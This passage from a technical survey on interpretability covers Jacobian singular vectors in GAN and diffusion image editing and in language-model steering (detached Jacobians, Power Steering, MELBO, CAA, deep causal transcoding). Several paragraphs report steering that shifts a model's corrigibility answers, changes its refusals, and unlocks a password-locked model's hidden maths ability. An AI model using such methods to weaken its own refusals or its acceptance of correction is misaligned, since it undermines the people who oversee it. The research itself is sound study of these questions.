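Acharya and colleagues conclude that PCA-based visualisations and low-rank approximations risk missing concept-level structure. Their measurements don't support this for PCA on activations, because $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vocabulary's output vectors, not of activations. It doesn't depend on the text the model processes. For example, if $\Sigma$ were $\mathrm{diag}(100,4,1)$ and the activation covariance were $\mathrm{diag}(1,4,100)$, a concept on axis 3 would lie along the last eigenvector of $\Sigma$ but the first principal component of the activations.

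The matrix $\Sigma$ is in fact closer to a Jacobian than to an activation covariance. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the scores of the tokens are $W_U h$. The Jacobian of the scores with respect to the final residual stream is then $W_U$ itself, and

$$W_U^\top W_U = m\,(\Sigma - \tau I).$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are therefore the right singular vectors of this Jacobian, and its eigenvalues, apart from the constants, are squared gains. The finding then means that, in most of the models tested, a push of fixed size along a concept direction at the final layer moves the token scores somewhat less than a push along a random direction. This is a reason to be cautious about truncating the SVD of the unembedding matrix, but it doesn't measure how much activations vary along the concept.

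The direct test would project the same 27 directions onto the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, with random directions as the control. Acharya and colleagues did not run this test, and they list activation-covariance spectra among the things that might show additional structure. The warning may well be right, but the better evidence for it comes from experiments on activations. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the model predicts text properly only when nearly all the principal components of the residual stream are kept.

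## Jacobian singular vectors in image generators

Researchers first found recognisable concepts with Jacobian singular vectors in image generators. The work focused on generative adversarial networks (GANs) from 2018 to 2022 and moved to diffusion models from 2023. A GAN's generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Nobody assigns meanings to the coordinates of $z$, so changing the age or pose of a generated face requires finding a direction in the space of $z$ that changes that attribute.

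### Directions in a GAN's latent space

The best-known early results came from PCA. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found components that controlled viewpoint, ageing, lighting and time of day. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes their procedure for StyleGAN and BigGAN. StyleGAN first maps $z$ to an intermediate code $w$, so they sampled many $z$ and ran PCA on the resulting $w$. BigGAN has no such code, so they ran PCA on the activations of an intermediate layer. PCA on $z$ itself would return arbitrary axes, because $z$ has equal variance in every direction.

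Their evidence was that the edits looked like those from earlier methods that used labels. However, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes the directions as sometimes recognisable but often entangled, and therefore uses a different tool.

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) presents SeFa, a method that needs no images. SeFa takes the weight matrix $A$ of an early linear step that the generator applies to the latent code and computes the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$. *OptGAN* (2022) describes this as approximately PCA on the weights. Since $A$ is also the Jacobian of that step, the eigenvectors are the Jacobian's right singular vectors. A linear map has the same Jacobian everywhere, so one decomposition serves every image, but it doesn't account for the later layers. *Self-Attention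 Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) applies a similar idea to the attention weights of diffusion models and reports directions for age, gender and smiling.

*A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (Ramesh, Choi and LeCun, 2018) studied the right singular vectors of the whole generator's Jacobian, which includes the later layers. The squared gain of such a direction is the sum of squared changes over all pixels, so the ranking favours edits that cover a lot of the picture, and a change in background brightness will usually rank above a wink.

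### Confining an edit with a null-space projection

To edit one part of an image, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, computed the Jacobian for the pixels of that region only. Its leading right singular vectors change the region most, but they may change the rest of the image too. So they computed a second Jacobian, for the pixels outside, and collected the right singular vectors with nonzero gain as the columns of $B_1$. From a direction $v$ for the region they then removed everything that affects the outside:

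$$p = (I - B_1B_1^\top)\,v .$$

The remainder lies in the null space of the outside Jacobian, the set of directions it maps to zero, so a small step along $p$ does not change the outside pixels.

Suppose the latent code has two coordinates, and a push $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ changes the region by $4\delta_1+3\delta_2$ and the rest of the image by $2\delta_2$. The unit direction that changes the region most is $(0.8, 0.6)$, which changes the region by 5 and the rest by 1.2. Only the second coordinate affects the rest, so removing the component along $(0,1)$ and rescaling to unit length gives $(1,0)$. This direction changes the region by 4, a fifth less than before, and leaves the rest unchanged.

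Real Jacobians are less obliging. Zhu and colleagues found theirs to be of full rank, which leaves no null space to project into. They assumed that the full rank came from sparse noise, and split $J^\top J$ into a low-rank matrix $L$ and a sparse matrix $S$ by minimising

$$\|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 ,$$

where $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$. They then used $L$ in place of the original.

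*Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) tested this assumption by varying the weight between the two terms. If the Jacobian were a low-rank matrix plus noise, the estimated rank should settle at the true rank. Instead, it kept falling until the supposed noise was more than half the size of the original matrix. The user therefore largely chooses the size of the null space. Zhu and colleagues in effect accept this when they suggest relaxing the projection to allow some directions that slightly change the area outside the edited region, since a mouth can hardly open if the chin must stay still.

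On StyleGAN2 faces, closing the eyes without the projection also altered the nose, mouth and hair. The projection made these other changes barely visible and reduced the mean squared error outside the edited area. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) later compared its own method with this one and found that the projection still left some side effects, such as changes in brightness and a face that shrank when its eyes closed.

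### The diffusion case, step by step

A diffusion model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes noise over many steps to produce a clean image $x_0$. At each step, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$. The model has no compact latent code to search. In a model that works on 256 × 256 colour images, $x_t$ has 196,608 numbers, and adding an arbitrary direction to it usually spoils the picture.

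Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, avoided this problem by using an activation inside the network. Their models were U-Nets, which compress the image to a bottleneck activation $h$ and then expand it again. Earlier work by Kwon, Jeong and Uh had found that directions in $h$ correspond to meaningful changes. It had also found that the space is roughly flat, so ordinary distances in it make sense, unlike distances between noisy images, which mostly reflect differences in noise.

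So Park and colleagues measured a step in $x_t$ by the step it causes in $h$. If $J = \partial h/\partial x_t$, the squared length of a small step $v$ is

$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = \|Jv\|^2 = v^\top J^\top J\, v .$$

Geometers call this a pullback metric because it carries distance in $h$ back to $x_t$. The unit steps that are longest under this metric are the leading right singular vectors $v_i$, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are the corresponding directions in the bottleneck. Park and colleagues kept 50 pairs, which they computed by power iteration (covered in the next section) because the full Jacobian is too large to handle. This took three to four minutes on one consumer graphics card, while computing three pairs took about ten seconds.

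An edit then has five steps.

1. Run the denoising process in reverse, from a real image to the noise $x_T$ that would generate it.
2. Denoise $x_T$ as far as a chosen step $t$.
3. Compute the singular vectors at $x_t$.
4. Pick one, $v$, and replace $x_t$ with $x_t + \gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t+v)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength.
5. Denoise the result the rest of the way.

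In step 4, they add the change that $v$ causes in the predicted noise, not $v$ itself. Adding $v$ directly gave similar edits but with more artefacts, and they say they don't know why.

Edits at the start of denoising ($t = T$) changed coarse properties such as age and species. Edits at $0.6T$ changed finer ones, such as facial expression or the colour of an animal's nose. This matches the usual account of diffusion, in which the model determines the overall layout first and the details later.

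Two of their findings concern the subspace more than the individual vectors. In the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, the Jacobian depends on the prompt. When they computed it with the prompt "lion", all three leading vectors made the image more lion-like, so orthogonal vectors need not represent different concepts. They also found that moving $x_t$ in a random direction ruined the image, but that projecting the direction onto the span of their 50 singular vectors first produced clean edits, such as a change of pose. Since random mixtures of these vectors also make sensible edits, there is good evidence that the subspace is special, but less evidence that each vector is.

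Some directions were entangled. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attributed to the small number of bearded women in the training images. In Stable Diffusion, some edits changed the image abruptly instead of gradually. Large changes of shape, such as turning a giraffe into a tiger, often failed.

### Editing the predicted clean image

The bottleneck has no pixels, so a mask can't select part of it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, therefore chose a different output for the Jacobian. At any step, the predicted noise implies an estimate of the finished image,

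$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. Their method, LOCO Edit, takes the SVD of $\partial\hat x_0/\partial x_t$ inside a mask, picks one of the top five right singular vectors, and projects out the top five for the area outside. It adds the result to $x_t$ once and denoises as usual.

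Chen and colleagues report two properties that make this work. With time scaled to run from 0 to 1, fewer than a tenth of the singular directions accounted for 98% of the sum of squared gains between $t=0.2$ and $t=0.7$. At about $t=0.7$, the Jacobian predicted the effect of steps as long as 40, while their edits used steps of at most 15. The Jacobian is low rank only in a relative sense, since a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers and a tenth of that is still over 1,200 directions. The projection removes five, so it blocks only the strongest leaks, but in their example images that was enough to make edits more local.

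There is a mathematical reason to expect these singular vectors to be meaningful. For an ideal denoiser, $\hat x_0$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, weighted by probability, and its Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t) .$$

So the singular vectors are the principal components of the possible images behind one noisy picture, not of activations across a dataset. If the noise hides whether a mouth is open, the possible images differ in the mouth, and a push in that direction changes the prediction a lot. Variance and gain rank the directions in the same order here, whereas they rank them in opposite orders in the three-axis example. The identity requires a symmetric Jacobian. Chen and colleagues measured the asymmetry in a small trained model and found it low between $t=0.6$ and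 $t=0.7$, within the range they use for editing.

### How people judged the edits

Park and colleagues mostly presented example images, while Chen and colleagues asked people to rate edits of celebrity faces. A local edit succeeded if the rater saw a change in only one major feature, such as the eyes, hair or mouth. An edit transferred to a second image succeeded if it changed the same features as in the first. Chen and colleagues compared their method with the bottleneck method of Park and colleagues and with NoiseCLR, Asyrp and BlendedDiffusion. NoiseCLR learns its directions from 100 images, and Asyrp and BlendedDiffusion rely on CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text.

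| Method | Local edits that succeeded | Transfers that succeeded | Images used | Time to find a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Jacobian | 32% | 14% | 1 | 8 seconds |
| NoiseCLR | 32% | 66% | 100 | 1 day |
| Asyrp | 47% | 58% | 100 | 475 seconds |
| BlendedDiffusion | 55% | not possible | 1 | 120 seconds |
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% | 1 | 79 seconds |

The test for local edits favours methods that use a mask. An edit that makes someone older changes both skin and hair, so it fails even if it looks convincing, and the bottleneck method was not designed to make local edits. The sample is also small. With 15 edits per method, the standard error on a score of 80% is about 10 percentage points, so the results establish the lead over the bottleneck method but not the lead over BlendedDiffusion.

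Automatic measures can also be misleading, since a method that leaves the image unchanged gets a perfect score on perceptual distance from the original. BlendedDiffusion scored better than LOCO Edit on this measure (0.03 against 0.08), but it sometimes failed to make the edit at all. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* does better by measuring both the change inside the region, which should be high, and the change outside it, which should be low.

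### Whether a direction works on other images

In GANs, a direction found from one image's Jacobian often works on other images. Zhu and colleagues used a hair-colour direction from one face to change the hair colour of people with other hairstyles, and a colour direction from one car worked on cars of different shapes in different positions. They concluded that computing the Jacobian for one image is enough.

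In diffusion models, how well a direction transfers between images depends on the timestep. Park and colleagues transferred directions through the bottleneck: they converted $v_i$ to its partner $u_i$, projected $u_i$ onto the span of the second image's left singular vectors, and converted the result back. This worked well at $t=T$, where the subspaces of different images are most alike, but poorly at $0.6T$, where they differ more. The method therefore transferred coarse edits but mostly failed on fine ones.

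LOCO Edit did much better in the raters' test without any conversion, although it edited these faces at $t=0.6$. This may be partly because face datasets put the eyes in about the same place in every photograph. A direction in $x_t$ is itself a picture, and Chen and colleagues' directions for eyes and lips look like eyes and lips. The directions still worked when features differed moderately in position and shape, but did almost nothing to images that lacked the feature. A GAN's latent code isn't laid out like a picture, which would explain why the car directions didn't depend on where the car was.

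### Why images suit the method

The SVD returns unlabeled directions. With images, a person can label a direction in seconds by looking at the edited picture, but this is still manual work. *SCALEX* (2025) criticizes both PCA and Jacobian methods for requiring this work, because it limits how many directions anyone can study.

An image generator's outputs also tend to vary smoothly. A small step closes an eye slightly and a longer one closes it further, so the viewer sees one property change while the rest of the image stays the same. In a language model, each token is chosen from a probability distribution, and a small step can shift all the probabilities without changing the text.

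The difference between two images is also useful. *ELROND* (2026) uses it to find directions in the text embedding $c$, the vectors that represent the prompt. For pairs of images with the same prompt, it computes the gradient of a loss that pushes the output from one image towards the other. By the chain rule, this multiplies the difference by $J^\top$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser with respect to $c$, which removes any change that the text can't control. *ELROND* then decomposes many such gradients into directions. These directions reflect differences between actual images, whereas a plain SVD of $J$ would return the directions to which the model is most sensitive.

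Even in image generators, smoothness has limits, as the abrupt jumps in Stable Diffusion show. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that straight-line moves often work poorly because realistic images don't fill the space evenly. To account for this, it derives a metric for diffusion models that requires no further training.

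## Jacobian singular vectors for one prompt in a language model

The same computation works in a language model. The interpreter picks one prompt, an activation $h$ and some later quantity $y = f(h)$, and looks for the directions with the highest gain. There is no picture to look at, so the interpreter has to decode the directions into words, or add them to the activations and see how the model behaves.

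### Power iteration with automatic differentiation

Power iteration avoids computing the full Jacobian row by row. It needs only products of the Jacobian and a vector, which automatic differentiation (the software that computes gradients during training) can compute directly.

A backward pass that starts from a vector $u$ at the output returns $J^\top u$. To get $Jv$, forward-mode differentiation carries $v$ through the network alongside the activations. Software that supports only backward passes can get it too. Since $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, the gradient of $v^\top (J^\top u)$ with respect to $u$ is exactly $Jv$, at the cost of two backward passes. A cheaper approximation runs the model on two slightly different activations:

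$$Jv \approx \frac{f(h+\epsilon v) - f(h-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) found the top direction in Stable Diffusion using this difference and an ordinary backward pass for $J^\top u$. It ran five iterations at the first denoising step where it steered and two at each later one, starting from the previous step's direction.

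To find the top $k$ right singular vectors:

1. Fill a $d \times k$ matrix $V$ with random columns and make them orthonormal.
2. For each column $v_j$, compute $w_j = Jv_j$ and then $z_j = J^\top w_j$.
3. Make the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$ orthonormal and use them as the new $V$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for $n$ rounds in all.
5. Compute $JV$ and diagonalise the small $k \times k$ matrix $(JV)^\top (JV) = RSR^\top$. The columns of $VR$ are the estimated right singular vectors, and the square roots of the diagonal entries of $S$ are their gains.

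Step 5 is there because the loop can settle on the right subspace before it has separated the vectors within it.

The loop takes $nk$ products with $J$ and $nk$ with $J^\top$. For 12 vectors and five rounds, that is 60 of each, or 180 backward passes if each product with $J$ takes two. Step 5 adds another 12 products. Computing every row of the Jacobian for one token position in Qwen3-14B would take 5,120 backward passes, one for each dimension of the residual stream.

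Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the component with the highest gain eventually dominates. In the three-axis example, with gains of 0.1, 3 and 4, a vector that starts with equal parts of each axis is 3.2 degrees from axis 3 after five rounds. If the gain on axis 2 were 3.9 instead of 3, the angle would still be 38 degrees. Near-ties cause as much trouble here as they do for covariance eigenvectors, and they are common in practice. In experiments with Qwen3 models, the gains beyond about the fifth were so close together that the individual vectors were noisy. It helps to compute a few more vectors than needed and discard the extras.

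### A matrix that reproduces one prediction

The Jacobian describes how the output changes. A matrix that produces the output itself might also be useful, because its singular vectors would break down the whole prediction. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed how to get such a matrix from a language model without changing its weights or predictions. The revised version of the paper is titled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*.

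Each nonlinear operation in these models can be written as $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. The method holds $A(x)$ fixed at its value for the current input when computing derivatives, which makes each operation linear. Golden calls the resulting derivative matrix the detached Jacobian, after the programming command for treating a quantity as a constant.

| Operation | Formula | Held constant | Still variable |
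|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x/\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ | $\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ | $x$ |
| Swish activation | $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ | the sigmoid | $x$ |
| Gated MLP (SwiGLU) | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx) \otimes Zx$ | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ | $Zx$ |
| Attention | $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$ | the softmax weights | $V = W_V x$ |

In the attention row, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three linear functions of the input. The softmax weights determine how much each position draws from each other position, and $V$ is the information it draws.

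The rest of the model only multiplies by fixed weight matrices and adds layer outputs to the residual stream, and chains and sums of linear maps are linear. So if $x_0^*, \dots, x_k^*$ are the embeddings of one particular sequence of tokens, the final output is

$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^+\, x_i^* ,$$

with one matrix $J_i^+$ per input token. There is no remainder, because nothing was approximated: every frozen term has exactly the value it had when the model ran. In double precision the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, which is rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, came nowhere near the model's output.

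The model's activation functions must contain a linear factor to leave free, as Swish and GELU do, and its linear and normalisation layers must have no biases, since a bias adds a constant instead of multiplying the input. Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 satisfy these conditions, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* also reports working versions for Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. A model with biases would need an extra constant term.

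### The right value with the wrong slope

A single Swish unit with $\beta=1$ shows how the detached Jacobian differs from the true derivative. At $x=2$ the sigmoid is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. The detached Jacobian holds the sigmoid constant, which gives a slope of 0.881, and $0.881 \times 2$ equals the output. The true derivative is 1.091 because increasing $x$ also increases the sigmoid, and $1.091 \times 2 = 2.182$, which does not match the output.

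If $x$ moves to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109. The true derivative predicts this correctly, while the detached one predicts 0.088. Of the two, only the detached Jacobian can be used to rebuild the output's value, even though its slope is wrong.

The true and detached Jacobians differ even more for normalisation. Doubling $x$ leaves $x/\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ unchanged, so the true Jacobian maps $x$ to zero, while the detached Jacobian maps it to the entire output.

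The singular values of the detached Jacobian $J_i^+$ don't predict the effect of a push, so they aren't gains in the sense used so far. They leave out any effect that works by changing the attention weights or the gates. For instance, a word such as "not" may matter mainly because it changes which other words later positions attend to. The detached Jacobian is computed with the resulting attention pattern held fixed, so it leaves out this effect.

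Exactness is also a weaker property than it sounds, because many matrices reproduce one output from one input. For a single input vector,

$$A = \frac{y^* x^{*\top}}{\|x^*\|^2}$$

does so for any network at all, and it has rank one whatever the network computes. Even within Golden's scheme there is a choice. In a SwiGLU layer one could hold $Zx$ and the sigmoid constant and leave $Wx$ free, and the result would be just as exact but would generally have different singular vectors. The case for the detached Jacobian therefore rests on how it is built, out of the model's own weights, gates and attention patterns. Exact reconstruction checks that the software is correct, and any interpretation needs separate evidence.

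The matrix also doesn't carry over to other inputs. In an image denoiser made of ReLU layers without biases, the ordinary Jacobian already reproduces the output, and it stays the same throughout a region of similar inputs. A transformer has no such regions, because its softmax weights and gates vary continuously. Golden notes that the matrices become extremely different a short distance from the original input and that every sequence needs a new computation. He adds that a language model only receives the embeddings of actual tokens, so its behaviour between them may not matter much. That is reasonable for explaining one prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants a concept direction that works on other prompts.

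### What the singular vectors decode to

The main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", for which Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden took the SVD of each $J_i^+$ and matched the right singular vectors, which lie in the input embedding space, to the nearest token embeddings. These included variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens with no clear relation to the prompt. He decoded the left singular vectors with the unembedding matrix and found possible next words such as "most" and "first".

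The same can be done for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only" for this prompt, the decoded tokens were unintelligible in the early layers and clear by layer 25. At layer 33, the leading left singular vector for one token gave "only", "first" and "last", while lower-ranked vectors for other tokens gave groups such as "coast", "coastline" and "beach", or "span", "platform" and "deck". Those groups look more like concepts than the leading vector's tokens do. Other vectors were harder to explain, such as one at layer 29 that decoded to "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Elvis".

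*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends the comparison to 100 short phrases in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. It proposes that the leading left singular vector holds common words that could continue the phrase, such as "the" and "a" after "To see", and that the next ones carry more meaning. Only 21 of the 100 phrases fitted the first pattern in both models. Qwen's lower-ranked vectors contained related words in other languages for 38 phrases and fragments of words for 33. After "The broken", for example, one vector gave Chinese tokens for a bicycle, a vase, a necklace and a window. Some of the decoded lists are striking, but no pattern held for most phrases.

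The singular values fall off very quickly. As a measure of dimension the paper uses the stable rank,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. For the first token, its average was 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in Llama. It was higher for later tokens in Qwen than in Llama. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer's output fell steadily with depth.

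A stable rank near 1 shows only that one direction is much stronger than the rest. It doesn't establish the conclusion of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. One singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.2 give a stable rank of 1.04, even though 101 directions reach the output. Stable rank also describes one matrix for one input, so a thousand prompts could each have a single dominant direction that differs from all the others.

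Golden also used the detached Jacobian to steer. He computed it at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge". He then ran a new prompt, multiplied its embeddings by the stored matrices, and mixed the result into that layer:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = \lambda\, h_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\, J^+_{\text{steer}}\, x_{\text{new}} .$$

Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B generated text about a trail of that name in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B generated text about a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

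Golden takes these results as evidence that the matrix captures real semantic representations. They are three pilot examples, one per model, with a single concept. They also used the whole matrix, so they don't test whether its individual singular vectors are concepts. And if a matrix has a stable rank near 1, then

$$J^+ x \approx \sigma_1 (v_1^\top x)\, u_1 ,$$

so its output points along $u_1$ almost regardless of the new prompt, which changes only the length and the sign. In that case the operator does little more than add a fixed vector. A comparison with simply adding $u_1$, or the steering phrase's own activation, would show whether the matrix contributes anything further.

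### Steering with layer-to-layer singular vectors

Power Steering, a method from 2026, uses the true Jacobian, which measures how activations at a target layer respond to a vector added at an earlier source layer. Its steering vectors are the Jacobian's top right singular vectors. The method needs only one prompt and does not require specifying a concept in advance.

The usual way to build a steering vector requires a named concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA takes a set of multiple-choice questions, appends to each one the answer that shows the target behaviour, and records the model's activations at a chosen layer. It then does the same with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations.

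Power Steering is closer to MELBO, an earlier method whose name stands for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours". Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change at the target layer when a vector $\theta$ is added at the source layer. MELBO fixes a size $R$ and uses gradient-based optimisation to find the unit vector $v$ that makes $\|\Delta(Rv)\|$ largest. For a small enough $R$,

$$\Delta(Rv) \approx R\,Jv ,$$

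and the best $v$ is the top right singular vector. Power Steering therefore solves the linear version of MELBO's problem, with no optimiser to tune. The comparison between them tests whether the curvature of the network matters at the sizes people use for steering.

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compared the three methods on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations for advanced AI risk. They measured how much each method changed the model's relative preference between the first tokens of the two answers, and they had a language model judge generated text. Power Steering and MELBO steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering was close to MELBO on token preferences and slightly worse on generated text, so the linear approximation appears to reduce performance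 only slightly.

They estimate that the computation takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. This matches five rounds of three passes each if the software processes all $k$ vectors as a batch, though each batched pass still requires more arithmetic as $k$ grows.

*Power Steering*, a March post about the method, describes a smaller comparison on the same model, testing corrigibility, or a model's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. MELBO and Power Steering each used one prompt, with layer 7 as the source and layer 32 as the target. CAA used 150 prompts and layer 22. On 60 test questions from each of two datasets, Power Steering performed about as well as MELBO, and both moved the answers further than CAA. CAA's one clear advantage was that it never stopped the model from choosing an answer, whereas the other two produced more and more unclear answers at large scales.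 All three methods shifted the typical answer, but on many questions the model still favoured the unintended one. A version of Power Steering that summed the Jacobians of 32 prompts did no better than the one-prompt version.

Two features of that smaller comparison favour the layer-to-layer methods. Each of these methods produced 12 candidate vectors, and the best was selected by its effects on the evaluation questions, whereas CAA produced only one vector. The methods also acted at different depths over the same range of scales. In Qwen3-8B, MLP layer outputs had norms of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. If Qwen3-14B is similar and the vectors were of equal length, a vector added at layer 7 was much larger relative to the activations than one added at layer 22 at the same scale. That would help explain both the stronger steering and the unclear answers.

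One experiment tested arithmetic in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model trained only to predict text. The prompts gave examples with answers but no working, then asked a question such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The model also answered without working, and was right about 6% of the time. The best vector from a search over 378 pairs of layers made it work through the steps and raised its accuracy to 90%.

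A search that large will turn up some vectors that work by chance, so the tests on other problems matter more. Accuracy on two-digit addition in the same format rose from 0% to 71%, and on problems with three variables from 6% to 85%. On harder word problems it fell from 79% to 68%. The unsteered model already multiplied correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vector most likely changed how the model approached the format without improving its arithmetic.

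### Whether high gain marks a concept

These methods assume that the directions a network amplifies most are the ones that mean something. A short calculation shows why that need not be so. Suppose a unit vector $c$ at the target layer measures some behaviour, so that $c^\top y$ is higher when the model is more inclined to show it. A push of size $\epsilon$ along $v_i$ changes this score by

$$\epsilon\, c^\top J v_i = \epsilon\,\sigma_i\,(c^\top u_i).$$

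The effect per unit of push is the gain times the alignment between $u_i$ and the behaviour. A direction with a gain of 10 and an alignment of 0.02 has an effect of 0.2, while one with a gain of 2 and an alignment of 0.5 has an effect of 1. A high-gain direction produces a large change at the target layer, but that change may have little effect on the behaviour.

In *Power Steering*, some lower-ranked vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the top one did. The best vector for corrigibility was number 9 of the 12, and the best one for arithmetic ranked second for its pair of layers. A large change in the probabilities sometimes produced only different formatting, or one nonsensical token followed by the usual answer. Steering worked best on prompts where the model was balancing two competing responses. On prompts for stories or code, it mostly changed style and layout.

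The vectors also don't match behaviours one to one, so a vector named after a behaviour would be only one of many that change it. Several orthogonal vectors from the same pair of layers could produce the same change in behaviour. The formula allows this whenever $c$ has a component along several of the $u_i$. At a given source layer, the top vector hardly depended on the target layer. For source layer 14 in Qwen3-8B, the vectors for targets 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. But vectors from different source layers that changed the same behaviour pointed in unrelated directions.

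The post includes a random-direction control only for its measurement of how strongly the unsteered activations extended along each vector. For the best arithmetic vector, the ratio to random directions was 3.68 on arithmetic prompts and 0.60 on word problems without mathematics, so the direction seems specific to arithmetic. Another vector improved accuracy about as much, but its ratio was 2.18 on arithmetic and 5.37 on the prompts without mathematics, so it may represent something more general, such as answering a question. The top-gain vectors for the same two pairs of layers scored 0.34 and 0.20 on arithmetic, which means the unsteered activations extended less along those directions than along random ones.

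These results don't show what steering with a random vector would do. A random vector of equal length would be a weak baseline, because its effect usually fades over the following layers, whereas the singular vectors were chosen to have effects that persist. A fairer baseline would scale the random vector until it changes the target layer by the same amount. A random mixture of the top singular vectors would be better still, since it also has high gain. If such mixtures steered just as well, steering would depend on the subspace rather than on the individual singular vectors, as Park and colleagues found with image edits.

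### Fitting the nonlinear part

There is a further reason why individual singular vectors may fail to match features: they have to be orthogonal. Suppose a network responds to two features $w_1$ and $w_2$, 60 degrees apart, and maps them to orthogonal outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$. Then

$$J = u_1 w_1^\top + u_2 w_2^\top, \qquad J^\top J = w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top .$$

This is twice the matrix $M$ from the earlier example with two features, so the right singular vectors again point along the sum and the difference of the feature directions. The Jacobian ranks directions by gain instead of variance, but its singular vectors are still orthogonal, so they can't match feature directions that aren't.

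Deep causal transcoding (DCT) tries to escape it by using more than the first derivative. It approximates the change at the target layer by a small network with one hidden layer,

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, g(v_\ell^\top \theta)\, u_\ell ,$$

where each $v_\ell$ is an input direction, $u_\ell$ is the corresponding output direction, $\alpha_\ell$ is a strength and $g$ is a fixed function. If $g$ is linear and the directions must be orthogonal, the best fit is the SVD of the Jacobian, so linear DCT and Power Steering are the same decomposition. A quadratic $g$ fits the second derivatives, which can identify directions that aren't orthogonal. An exponential $g$ draws on derivatives of every order.

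In the two-feature example, the extra derivatives help identify the individual features when the push is large enough. Suppose the response to each feature grows exponentially, so that a push $\theta$ moves the output by $e^{w_\ell^\top\theta}-1$ along each $u_\ell$. For a push of length 1, the direction halfway between the features has a larger effect than either feature alone (1.95 against 1.84), as the Jacobian predicts. For a push of length 5, pushing along one feature has the larger effect (148 against 106), and a search for the most influential direction ends up within a degree of a true feature. If the push is too small, the features blur together, but if it is too large, both the linear and nonlinear effects may be noise from activations the model never produces.

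Experiments on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat compared the variants by fitting each to 2 to 16 prompts, choosing its best vector on 32 prompts that included those, and testing that vector on 100 held-out prompts. The test measured changes in refusal, which Power Steering vectors can also affect. Exponential DCT did best at every number of prompts, followed by quadratic DCT and then the linear versions. In another experiment, on a maths model whose abilities were locked behind a password, the best exponential vector raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 3% to 23%.

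Among the linear versions, a rough one that replaced the full output with 32 random projections of it unexpectedly beat the exact SVD. Its singular vectors tend to be mixtures of the exact ones, weighted towards those with high gain. The better performance of these mixtures is more evidence that there is no special reason to treat the exact singular vectors as features.

The nonlinear versions require training. Exponential DCT starts from an initial guess, repeatedly updates all its directions using gradients, and makes them orthogonal at the start of each round so that they don't all converge on the same feature. The user also has to choose $R$ and the number of directions. Fitting takes little compute compared with training an SAE. Ten rounds with 512 directions take 5,120 backward passes per prompt, compared with 4,096 for that model's full Jacobian.

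## Averaged Jacobians and the Jacobian lens

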